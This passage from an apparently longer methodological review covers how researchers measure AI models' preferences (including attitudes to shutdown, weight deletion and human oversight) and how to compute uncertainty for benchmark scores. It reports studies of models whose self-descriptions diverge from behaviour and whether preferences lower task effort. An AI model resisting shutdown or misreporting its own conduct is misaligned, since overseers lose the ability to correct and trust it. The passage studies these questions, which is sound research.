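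These correlations describe the average ranking of the outcomes, so they don't directly show whether the instruments agree about how models differ. Hung examined this by analysing each outcome separately. The table shows seven of the 15 outcomes.

| Outcome | Variance between models that persists across instruments | Variance between models that changes with the instrument | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
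| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.894 |
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.746 |
| Shutdown | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.305 |
| Running as parallel copies | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.255 |
| Memory across conversations | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.000 |
| Weight deletion | 0.000 | 0.683 | 0.000 |

The coefficient of 0.894 shows that the instruments largely agreed on which models were more willing to accept human oversight, relative to the other outcomes, but it doesn't show that the models like oversight.

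The models differed more on weight deletion than on any other outcome, but how they differed depended on the instrument. Its coefficient of zero therefore doesn't show that models are indifferent to weight deletion. On parallel copies, the models barely differed with any instrument. The coefficient was also zero for reduced computing power and for leaving a distressing conversation, an ability that Anthropic has already given some Claude models.

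The coefficients for single outcomes are very imprecise because they come from only five models. A standard calculation that assumes normally distributed effects gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.99 for human oversight and 0.14 to 0.97 for criticism. Even the figure for human oversight is probably somewhat too high, because the highest of 15 noisy estimates tends to be inflated by chance. The zeros are just as uncertain, so models could still differ consistently on weight deletion or memory.

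### Shared preferences and differences between models

The 87.6 per cent covers only the differences between models, so it is not the share of a model's preferences that comes from the instrument. If all five models prefer engaging work to repetitive work on every instrument, that preference is part of the outcome component, which the calculation leaves out.

For a claim about what one model prefers, shared preferences should count as part of the signal. By the same logic, shifts that an instrument causes in all models should count as instrument effects. From Hung's components, the share that depends on the instrument is then

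(0.3124 + 0.1963) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + 0.3124 + 0.1963) = 0.70

Under this definition, the coefficient rises from 0.051 to 0.21 for one instrument and one repeat, and from 0.348 to 0.65 for five instruments and five repeats. The instrument still accounts for most of the repeatable variation, but a model's own ranking of the outcomes is much easier to measure than how that ranking differs from other models' rankings.

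The choice of models also matters, because similar models leave few differences to find. The average profiles of the five remaining models correlated between 0.62 and 0.95 with one another. None of the three excluded models correlated above 0.60 with any of the five. Noise probably explains the low correlations for Hermes, which gave few usable answers, but not for Llama, which lost very few scores. Keeping more varied models might have increased the differences that persist across instruments. If the component for those differences had been twice as large and nothing else had changed, the instrument share would have been 78 per cent.

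The overall estimates are also imprecise. Calculated in the same way as for single outcomes, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.04 to 0.58 for the coefficient of 0.348, and roughly 73 to 99 per cent for the instrument share. Hung's data support the conclusion that the instrument matters a great deal, but not the exact figure or the estimate of 38 instruments. Gringras had the same problem when estimating whether models keep their relative safety scores across tests and software set-ups. With five models, the coefficient was 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 0.879.

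### Effects of the scoring

Standardising the scores set the overall effects of model and instrument, and their interaction, to zero, so the study can't show whether one model is more accepting of every outcome than another, or whether some instruments make all models look more accepting.

Standardising also gives weak preferences the same spread as strong ones. Gemini, one of the five models in the main analysis, gave an exchange rate of exactly zero 96 per cent of the time. The other 4 per cent of its answers determined its whole profile on that instrument, so a small quirk in them could have looked like a large difference from other models. But removing any one model or instrument left the share at 0.784 or higher, so this case can't explain most of the result.

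The verbal scale may contain an error. Hung based its wording for unpleasant outcomes on Keeling and colleagues' study but wrote his own for pleasant ones. Both negative correlations between instruments involve this scale, and Hung acknowledges that a reversed score could have produced them.

A complete reversal seems unlikely, because correcting it would turn the correlation of 0.86 between the two points games into −0.86. An error that affected only the pleasant outcomes is still possible. The share was at least 0.813 without the verbal scale, so the main result doesn't depend on that scale.

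The five instruments are also less varied than their number suggests, since two pairs of them are closely related. A similar overlap had a large effect in Noël, where six test prompts were combined with six ordinary ones to make 36 pairs, many of which shared a prompt. Treating the pairs as independent gave a coefficient of 0.629, while an analysis that allowed for the overlap gave 0.257. Hung's 0.348 may similarly overstate how well the results would carry over to an unrelated instrument.

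### Artefacts and different questions

The two instruments may measure different things, so even a precise estimate of 87.6 per cent would not mean that 87.6 per cent of the measured differences were artefacts. Forced choice measures which outcome a model prefers, while the points game measures what it will give up after being told to maximise points. A model that strictly follows that instruction will pick 3 at every level, whatever its attitude to shutdown.

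Part of Hung's result seems to come from such differences. For four of the outcomes, the verbal scale varied something other than intensity, such as probability or delay. Excluding these outcomes lowered the instrument share from 0.876 to 0.777.

Answers can also diverge when the instruments use the same unit, so standardising doesn't always explain the difference. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked models how they would vote on proposals with a yearly tax. A Claude Haiku model always voted yes when the tax was $3,000. When it was asked for the most it would pay, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though that prompt gave it a higher income. Letting the model reason before naming a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8.

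*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) argues that researchers should treat prompts as interchangeable samples only if they measure the same thing, which requires the same task and answer format. A change of format should be a separate factor in the design. By this rule, Hung's instruments are not interchangeable samples, so it makes little sense to ask how many more of them a study would need.

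Messing's rule is sensible when a researcher has a precise question and wants to average out the effects of wording. But the researchers who designed these instruments described their results as general model preferences, not just as choices between two states of the world or behaviour in a points game. Hung's design is a fair test of claims that broad, and if it shows that the instruments measure different things, the claims need to be narrower.

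Determining which instrument is right takes an independent standard, which the variance components don't provide. Some other uses of language models do have one. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 models rate 189 interviews and compared the ratings with questionnaires the participants had filled in themselves. Lin tested each model with every combination of five wordings and three answer formats: the digits 0 to 3, the letters A to D, and the same letters in reverse order.

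The choice of model explained 30.0 per cent of the variance in the scores, while stable differences between participants explained only 10.5 per cent. Another 15.8 per cent arose because changing the format shifted models' scores by different amounts. Reversing the letters typically changed the share of people a model flagged as depressed by 21 percentage points.

Lin had the questionnaires, so the study could also show which format worked best. It measured how often a model gave a higher score to someone who had screened positive for depression than to someone who had not. The typical figure was 78 per cent with digits, 71 per cent with letters and 66 per cent with reversed letters. The models had up to 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning, so the differences may be smaller in leading systems. Nobody has a comparable standard for checking whether a model minds losing its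 memory.

The instrument share also depends on which instruments a researcher includes. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that three common prompting strategies accounted for little of the variance. Messing similarly found that the wording of the prompt explained 2.7 per cent of the variance in a multiple-choice test. Messing had excluded one version of the prompt because it didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so the length limit cut off many replies. Including that version and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70 per cent.

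### Planning a crossed study

A researcher should start with a small pilot that runs every combination of instrument, model and item at least twice. With only one run per combination, the researcher can't separate the three-way interaction from chance variation. The researcher can then use the variance components from the pilot to decide whether to spend the remaining budget on instruments, items or repeats.

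The instruments should be of different types, because forced choice, a points game and a free-text question would test a claim more severely than three versions of forced choice. Hung suggests limiting exchange rates to a fixed range and allowing longer replies, which should reduce missing scores. The researcher should also vary the surrounding task if the claim is meant to hold in ordinary use. Hung kept that task constant, but Trhlik and colleagues found that it can change a model's exchange rates substantially.

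Adding models is the best way to make the estimates more precise, especially those for single outcomes. Before collecting data, the researcher should decide whether the claim is about one model's ranking of the outcomes or about differences between models, since Hung's components give a coefficient of 0.65 for the first and 0.35 for the second.

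## Checking a preference against other answers and against behaviour

If a researcher infers from a model's answers that it prefers writing metaphors to sorting words, that preference should also help predict how the model rates the two tasks, which one it picks when it has to do the work, and what it chooses when the list of words gets longer.

Repeating a question can't show that the answers measure a real preference. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), five runs of a language model labelled the same texts with agreement above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but the labels could still have measured the wrong thing. Predicting further answers in the same format is only slightly better evidence, because any bias the format causes will affect those answers too.

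| Test | What a pass suggests | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Do ratings, choices and free text agree about the same items? | The result doesn't depend on one way of answering | The formats measure different things, or one of them measures badly |
| Does the preference predict what the model does? | The preference can affect users | The preference affects only answers about preferences, or the task was too insensitive to show an effect |
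| Do choices change consistently when the stakes change? | The model responds to what is at stake | The model responds to something else in the wording, or the changes were too small to matter |

### Ratings, choices and free answers on the same items

For *STONIC*, Chetvergov and colleagues took 5,144 situations from four existing collections: 3,000 conflicts over AI policy and deployment, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, 680 short moral choices and 104 longer social situations. The social situations came with five ready-made responses each and the others with two. The researchers tested 35 configurations, each a model with downloadable weights and fixed settings. Twenty had training to follow instructions, and 15 were base models. Each configuration had four tasks:

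1. Rate each response separately, on six steps from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
2. Choose between two responses, in both orders.
3. Say freely what should be done and why, without seeing the responses.
4. Choose between its own free answer and each ready-made response, again in both orders.

Only 17 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices to compare. In ten of them, ratings predicted choices and the result passed every check the researchers had set in advance. These ten chose the response they had rated higher 67 to 86 per cent of the time, and typically about 73 per cent, where chance would give 50 per cent.

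The ratings of the other seven also predicted their choices in all four collections, but they gave too few usable answers to reach the required 80 per cent in each collection. The evidence that ratings and choices agree is therefore stronger than "10 of 17" suggests. The 73 per cent may also be an underestimate, because pairs with equal ratings counted as half a success. If a quarter of the pairs had equal ratings, the model would have chosen the higher-rated response in about 80 per cent of the rest.

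Free answers are harder to compare, because someone has to decide which values a text expresses. Chetvergov and colleagues used software that scores texts on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, benevolence and power. They built three profiles for each model, one each from its ratings, choices and free answers. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers.

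Part of that drop may come from the scoring. Ratings and choices concerned the same ready-made responses, so an error in scoring a response entered both profiles and made them more alike. The free answers were new texts, with their own scoring errors. The correlation for any single model is also imprecise, because correlations between unrelated rankings of ten values have a standard deviation of 0.33.

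Comparing individual situations gave a less favourable result. On a measure where identical profiles score 1 and unrelated ones 0, a model's free answer was typically only 0.07 closer to its ratings of the same situation than to its ratings of a random one. The same comparison between choices and ratings gave a median difference of about 0.67. The models' free answers apparently reflected some of their general tendencies but had little to do with how they rated the responses to a particular situation.

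Five text scorers gave different results for the same free answers. One found no value in 47 per cent of them, while the other four found at least one in over 96 per cent. When one of the five was used as the reference, the others matched its leading value in 31 to 82 per cent of answers. People who labelled 200 answers agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of about 0.42). Some of the gap between formats may therefore reflect the difficulty of reading values from text.

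Chetvergov and colleagues collected only one answer to each question, at temperature zero. Without repeats, they could not measure how consistent the answers within each format were, or correct the correlations for noise.

Position affected the choices of all 18 configurations that had enough data to test. Ten leaned towards option A and eight away from it, and the share of A choices ranged from 39 to 66 per cent.

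The models also strongly preferred their own free answers to the ready-made responses. Chetvergov and colleagues scored each comparison as +1 if the model's own answer won in both orders, −1 if the ready-made response did, and 0 if the winner changed with the order. All 17 configurations with enough data had a positive average score, and the median of these averages was 0.79.

This could mean that free answers and choices express the same preference, or that the models preferred fuller texts or texts in their own style. The prompt had asked for reasons in the free answer, while many of the ready-made responses only named an action. Offering the models another model's free answers would help separate these explanations.

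### Advice, refusals and quality of work

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences predict their behaviour when nobody tells them to act on those preferences. To measure preferences, they asked five leading models, which the paper doesn't name, to compare 72 potential donation recipients. Each question asked which of two recipients had the more positive impact on the world, and they covered all 2,556 pairs five times. A direct ranking of 36 recipients gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. They then tested behaviour in separate conversations.

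| Behaviour | Relation to the measured preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients should get $1,000 | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advising a user how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to advise on a pair | More refusals for less preferred recipients in all five models, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions when a correct answer would earn the recipient a donation | Better for preferred recipients in two models, worse in one, no clear relation in two |
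| Completing longer tasks that use software tools | No significant difference in any model |

The correlations for advice are limited evidence of a preference, because the question of which recipient does the most good is almost the same as the question of which one should get a donation. Both prompts also required the model to reply with a name. A model could pass this test by judging charities consistently, without having any preference of its own.

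The refusals are better evidence, although their correlations are lower. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a usable answer, up to 100, so the measure did not depend on which name the model gave. Even so, a preference may not have caused the refusals, because training could make a model both cautious about controversial organisations and likely to rate them poorly.

On the reading questions, one model's accuracy correlated with its preferences at 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred, a difference a user would not notice. Correlation measures how consistent a relationship is, and with more than 9,000 questions per recipient, even a tiny difference can be consistent.

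There were too few attempts at the longer tasks to detect an effect that small. Slama and colleagues compared each model's five most preferred recipients with its five least preferred, with 1,325 attempts per group on the general tasks and 400 on the cybersecurity tasks. If a model solved half of the tasks, the two groups' success rates would have had to differ by roughly 4 percentage points on the general tasks and 7 on the cybersecurity tasks for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

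Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more demanding test. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. On average, these utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the text won, a sponsor would fund something from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking, depending on the version.

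Three language models judged the texts without seeing what the sponsor would fund. Texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95 per cent interval of 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and writing task showed a significant advantage.

A null result like this could also mean that the judges could not detect better writing, so Zhou and Ackerman included checks. When they urged the model to make an effort, its texts won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, and the improvement was significant in 25 of 28 combinations. Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent against texts written for no cause. So the judges could detect differences, and the promised consequence could affect the writing.

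The experiment shows that a ranking can predict nearly all of a model's further choices and still have little or no effect on how well the model performs. The ranking could still be meaningful, because developers train models to help every user, and a model that always does its best would write equally well for either outcome. Slama and colleagues also suggest that this training may suppress the effects of preferences.

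Researchers can also compare a model's decisions with its stated priorities. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases and asked how likely the patient was to have a condition. They separately asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They used the probabilities and decisions to estimate how much weight each model gave to avoiding each kind of mistake.

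If deferring is not an option, a model should diagnose illness when the probability p satisfies

p > 1 / (1 + R)

where R is the cost of missing an illness divided by the cost of a false alarm. A model that describes a missed illness as four times as bad should diagnose illness above 20 per cent. If it does so only above 50 per cent, its decisions treat the two mistakes as equally bad. Yamin and colleagues found that all the models they tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, had trouble describing the costs that best explained their decisions.

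Other researchers have found similar gaps. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how models described their own habits, such as flattering users, with how they behaved. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences from established elicitation tasks did not consistently account for models' strategic behaviour. The models in the second study were playing assigned characters, so the mismatch may partly reflect how well they kept to the role.

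### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues offered 20 models shorter and longer versions of six kinds of task, and the models had to do the tasks they chose. Three kinds were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Each model made 900 choices, 150 for each kind of task.

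When the researchers compared jobs that needed similar amounts of text, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version for tedious work than for creative work. A general preference for shorter output would not explain this difference, because it would apply to both kinds of work. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't, although the second correlation could be due to chance.

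In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer and then answered it. A model's favourite category typically scored over 600 Elo points above its least favourite, which means the model would choose the favourite over the other about 97 per cent of the time. The models largely agreed with one another, with a median correlation of 0.79 across ten categories. They agreed less about professional assignments, where the median was 0.53 across nine sectors of the economy.

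The study also tested whether behaviour in one setting predicts choices in another. Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything, and another model labelled 84 per cent of the 400 essays "contemplative". They then had a model write 20 questions to elicit similar essays, and mixed these with 180 real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the new questions to all nine categories of real ones.

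Free writing and choosing between two questions are very different formats, so this agreement is good evidence of a shared taste for such topics. The evidence would be stronger with a control group of artificial questions on topics that models seldom choose, because the 20 artificial questions may have differed from the real ones in ways other than topic. The experiment also didn't test models' choices when they didn't have to do the work, so it can't show whether having to do the task changed what they chose.

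### Changing what is at stake

If a model prefers a mediocre generator to some other outcome, it should also prefer an excellent generator to that outcome. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this principle to test the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that large models have coherent values. They took outcomes from that study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing the quality or severity of one feature but not the number of items. Each outcome and its six variants formed a seven-step ladder. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the steps, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

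Each model compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair at temperature zero, with the order reversed in half of the trials. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the seven steps beat one statement. A curve counted as consistent if

p_1 ≤ p_2 ≤ ... ≤ p_7

where p_1 is the win rate of the worst version and p_7 that of the best. A single fall anywhere meant failure. The table shows five of the 16 configurations, with the average for all of them.

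| Configuration | Preferred the better step in direct comparisons | Curves that never fell | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, no reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 base | Not reported | 10.1% | 87.4% |
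| Average of all 16 | 97.3% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

The models nearly always recognised the better of two steps when they saw both. But on average, about four curves in ten fell at some point. In those cases, a model might prefer an improved outcome to the original, yet choose the original over a third outcome more often than it chose the improved one over that same outcome.

This is evidence against perfectly coherent preferences, but the 59.5 per cent figure makes the inconsistency look worse than it is. Each curve has six steps at which it can fall, and an independent chance of about 8 per cent at each step would be enough to produce this result. Overall, the win rates also followed a rising curve closely, and the step number helped to predict choices that were left out of the fitting.

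A high score doesn't always mean the model is responding to the stakes. A model that rejected all seven versions every time would also pass the test, because its curve would be flat. The curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat, so its top score may partly reflect choices that the changes were too small to reverse. The base model's low score is hard to compare with the others because Ajayi and colleagues used its token probabilities instead of sampled answers. A dip too small to show up in 20 trials could therefore make its curve fail.

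Reasoning raised the share of consistent curves in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, by 17 to 33 percentage points, but GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, so larger models were not reliably more consistent. Comparisons between topics are less reliable, because religion had only one ladder and personal freedom only three.

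Other researchers have varied quantities directly. In their points game, Mikaelson and colleagues collected 50 answers at each of the 11 levels of the cost. They fitted

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b_0 + b_1 × level

where p is the probability of taking the most points. The model becomes equally likely to take them or not at level −b_0/b_1. The level had a significant effect in 47.9 per cent of the combinations of model and cost or reward, but the switching point lay within the tested range in only 31.3 per cent.

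*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models whether a user should accept inconvenience for payments between €0.10 and €1,000. Answers often changed sharply when the inconvenience went from none to a little, and Mixtral turned down €1,000 for a 10-kilometre walk. But models can respond predictably in simpler decisions. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model was less likely to choose a product when its price was higher and more likely to when its quality was higher, although the strength of these effects varied with the context.

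A model may also respond in the right direction but too weakly for a test to detect. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had models rate how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose between £0.20 and £12. The ratings grew roughly as the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37, depending on the model. With a power of 0.37, a gain 60 times as large gets a rating about 4.5 times as high, but with a power of 0.03 the rating is only 13 per cent higher. A researcher should therefore test some very large changes before concluding that the amount has no effect on a model's answers.

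### Behavioural tasks have format effects too

The format of a behavioural task can also affect its results. Wang and colleagues found position effects even though the models had to do the tasks they chose. On professional assignments, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 Elo points, so it would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks 257 times as often as the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second option when choosing questions and the first when choosing assignments. The researchers randomised the order and estimated the position effect separately, which removes most of the effect from their rankings.

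It did not remove the problem from their measure of coherence, which used the raw choices. More capable models seemed to make more coherent choices between assignments, but among the 13 models without a strong position bias, the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

The objection is correct, so behaviour shouldn't automatically be trusted over a model's stated preferences. When Mahajan and colleagues changed only the options in the stated questions, agreement between stated preferences and choices in dilemmas rose sharply. A gap between stated preferences and behaviour can therefore come from how either one was measured. Hung found that most of the measured differences between models depended on the instrument, and the same may well be true of behavioural tasks.

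Agreement between very different methods is still informative, because they are less likely to share the same errors. Suppose a real preference accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in each of two measures, a quirk of the format for 60 per cent and random noise for the rest. If both measures have the same quirk, they will correlate at 0.8. If their quirks are unrelated, they will correlate at only 0.2, all of it due to the preference. A moderate correlation between unlike methods can therefore be better evidence than a very high one between similar methods. This is why Slama and colleagues' results on refusals are more persuasive than their results on advice.

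Different methods can still agree for the wrong reason. The results of both may depend on how familiar or controversial an option is, as may have happened with the refusals. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) warns that researchers who check a new measure only against older ones risk repeating mistakes in how the older ones defined the concept. For example, if researchers have always treated judgements about a charity's impact as preferences, another measure that agrees with those judgements won't correct the mistake.

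A researcher should therefore choose a second method that could go wrong in different ways from the first, and state in advance what result the preference predicts and how large the effect should be. The study also needs a check like Zhou and Ackerman's instruction to make an effort. If a direct instruction doesn't change the behaviour either, the researcher can conclude little about the preference from its failure to do so.

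## What repeats and formats mean for benchmark scores from a single run

A benchmark score depends on chance, the choice of questions and the format, even though benchmark questions, unlike questions about preferences, have correct answers. Suppose a model answers 78 of 100 questions correctly in one run. A second run might give 75 or 80, and another 100 questions of the same kind might give 72 or 84. To judge whether the model is better than another that scored 74, readers need to know how much scores vary between runs and between sets of questions.

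### Variation between and within questions

Let p_i be the probability that the model answers question i correctly. The score for a single answer then has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and averaging the scores from R independent runs divides this variance by R.

The questions also differ in difficulty. Let V_b be the variance of p_i between questions, and let V_w be the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance within questions. The average score on a randomly drawn question then varies by V_b because some questions are harder than others, and by V_w/R because the model's answers are partly random. The test score is an average over N questions, so its variance is

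Var(score) = (V_b + V_w/R) / N

More questions reduce both parts, while more runs reduce only the second.

A single run can't separate V_b from V_w. When answers score 1 or 0, V_b + V_w always equals s(1 − s), where s is the expected score. For a model that scores 83 per cent, the total is 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14, whether the model fails the same questions every time or has an 83 per cent chance of answering each question correctly. It takes at least two runs to tell these cases apart.

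### The same questions or similar ones

The formula treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool, but a reader may be interested only in the questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that the same percentage can describe. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it.

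For benchmark accuracy the questions stay the same, so the variance is only V_w/(NR), which enough runs can bring close to zero.

In the first of Miller's two temperature examples, where p_i is spread evenly between 0 and 1, V_b is 1/12 and V_w is 1/6. For a test of 100 questions, the formulas give these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Runs | Share of variance removed (similar questions) | Standard error for similar questions | Standard error for the same questions |
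|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 5/9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 2/3 | 2.9 | 0 |

A company that wants to know how often a model will solve its programmers' future problems needs the third column. A developer checking whether an update has changed the results on a fixed set of tests needs the fourth. Most claims about a model's ability call for the third column, because they cover questions beyond those tested. However, benchmark builders rarely draw their questions at random from a defined pool, so the "similar questions" are partly an idealisation.

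A single-run score is enough to estimate the uncertainty for similar questions, as long as the questions are independent of one another. For a score s on N questions, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/N), so a score of 78 per cent on 100 questions has a 95 per cent interval of about 70 to 86 per cent. The interval for the same questions would be narrower, but calculating it requires V_w.

Keller and colleagues also tested a method called the generalised linear mixed model on results from 22 leading models and three benchmarks. In the simplest version of such a model,

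ln(p_mi / (1 − p_mi)) = a_m − d_i

where p_mi is the probability that model m answers question i correctly, a_m is the model's ability and d_i is the question's difficulty. The method estimates the difficulties from all the models' answers together, so it can give narrower intervals than an analysis of one model at a time. It also needs more assumptions, for instance that the difficulties follow a particular distribution.

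NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83 per cent. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other involves judging whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on individual table questions, but those questions differed more from one another. Extra runs would therefore improve the estimate more for the logic task, despite the similar averages.

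### How much repeats helped on 99 coding problems

Repeats can help much less in real tests than in Miller's invented example. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances for 16 models. They took the 100 newest public problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and dropped one because five requests about it got no reply. Each model wrote five Python programs for each of the other 99 problems with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3. The researchers used LeetCode's own tests to grade each of the 15,840 programs as pass or fail.

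Compared with one run, unlimited runs would divide the variance for similar questions by

1 + V_w/V_b

which is 3 in Miller's example. For the median model in the coding study it was 1.34, so repeats could remove at most a quarter of the variance. The width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance, so the interval would shrink by only 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14 per cent. The limit ranged from about 2 per cent for Qwen-Turbo to 23 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures leave out two models whose settings were inconsistent or outside the researchers' control.

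The limit is low because a model's result on a given problem usually stayed the same across runs. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on 79.7 per cent of problems. If p_i were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, that share would be only a third.

The result may not hold for other tests. V_w shrinks as the temperature falls, and Zhou and colleagues point out that researchers who sample many programs per problem usually set the temperature between 0.6 and 1. Repeats would also help more on a test with more problems that are moderately difficult for the models.

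#### Why pooling the runs gives the wrong interval

Five runs of 99 problems produce 495 results per model, and it is tempting to treat them as 495 independent answers. But a model that fails a problem once will probably fail it again, so the second failure adds little information about other problems. The three possible calculations are:

| Calculation | Variance of the score |
|---|---|
| Pooled answers | (V_b + V_w) / (NR) |
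| Similar problems | (V_b + V_w/R) / N |
| The same problems | V_w / (NR) |

Let ρ be V_b/(V_b + V_w), the share of the variance that lies between problems. Dividing the second row by the first shows that the correct interval for similar problems is √(1 + (R − 1)ρ) times as wide as the pooled one. With the median ρ of 0.744 and five runs, this factor is 1.99. For the same problems, the pooled interval is too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), or 1.98. Zhou and colleagues measured median factors of 2.05 and 1.96, so the pooled interval was wrong by about a factor of two in both cases.

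#### Why most neighbouring ranks were unresolved

To compare models with neighbouring ranks, the researchers repeatedly drew 99 problems at random from the original 99, allowing the same problem to appear more than once, and then redrew the runs within each problem. They used the same drawn problems for both models. If the models' order reversed too often, the researchers couldn't rank one above the other with 95 per cent confidence.

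This happened for 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs, including those among the top three. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, one came out ahead in only 57 per cent of draws. More runs would have done little to separate these models, because most of the uncertainty came from having only 99 problems.

The models in an unresolved pair may still differ, since models ranked next to each other are the hardest to separate. For all but one model, the 95 per cent interval for its rank covered two to four places, so the ranking did distinguish models further apart. The test also concerns performance on similar problems. If only the same 99 problems are considered, the interval for a single score is about a quarter as wide, and some of the 12 pairs might differ reliably.

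#### Choosing between more runs and more questions

If good questions cost nothing, the best plan is to ask each one once. In Miller's example, 600 questions asked once give a standard error of 2.0 points for similar questions, compared with 3.3 points for 100 questions asked six times. In practice, someone has to write and check new questions. If a question costs c_q and an answer costs c_a, the most precise plan for a fixed budget uses

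R = √((V_w × c_q) / (V_b × c_a))

runs. Zhou and colleagues put V_w/V_b at 0.28 for their data, so about five runs make sense when a new problem costs as much as 100 answers, and one or two when it costs as much as ten.

They recommend a pilot of two or three runs to estimate V_b and V_w. In their data, a pilot on half of the problems predicted 1 + V_w/V_b on the other half with an average error of 0.18 to 0.27. That error is large for a quantity with a median of 1.34, but it would be small enough to distinguish this test from one like Miller's.

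### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, the researcher can compare them question by question. Suppose models A and B each answer 200 questions once, with these invented results:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 134 | 22 |
| A wrong | 12 | 32 |

Model A scores 78 per cent and model B scores 73 per cent. If the researcher treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the 5-point difference is

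√(0.78 × 0.22/200 + 0.73 × 0.27/200) = 0.043

or 4.3 points. But this ignores that both models found mostly the same questions hard. The paired method gives each question a difference of +1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is correct and 0 otherwise. The variance of these differences is 34/200 − 0.05² = 0.1675, and the standard error is √(0.1675/200), or 2.9 points. The 95 per cent interval for A's lead runs from −0.7 to 10.7 points. Pairing has cut the uncertainty by a third at no cost, but the test still can't show that A is better on similar questions.

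Repeats can help more here than they do for a single score. The variance of a paired difference is

(Var(p_A − p_B) + (V_w,A + V_w,B)/R) / N

where p_A and p_B are the two models' chances on the same question. Pairing removes the difficulty that the models share, so chance makes up more of what is left. Suppose further runs show that V_w is 0.05 for each model. Chance then accounts for 29 per cent of the variance of A's own score, but for 0.10 of the 0.1675, or 60 per cent, in the comparison. With five runs, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.1 points. If the lead is still 5 points, its interval runs from 0.9 to 9.1, and the researcher can conclude that A is better.

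The 14 per cent limit that Zhou and colleagues found applies to single scores, so it isn't a reason to avoid repeating a close comparison. Detecting small differences still takes many questions. In this example, a margin of error of 2 points would take about 1,600 questions asked once, or about 840 asked five times each.

Both methods assume that the questions are independent. Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recalculated the standard errors for some Anthropic models to account for these groups. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it tripled.

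### Error from prompts and judges

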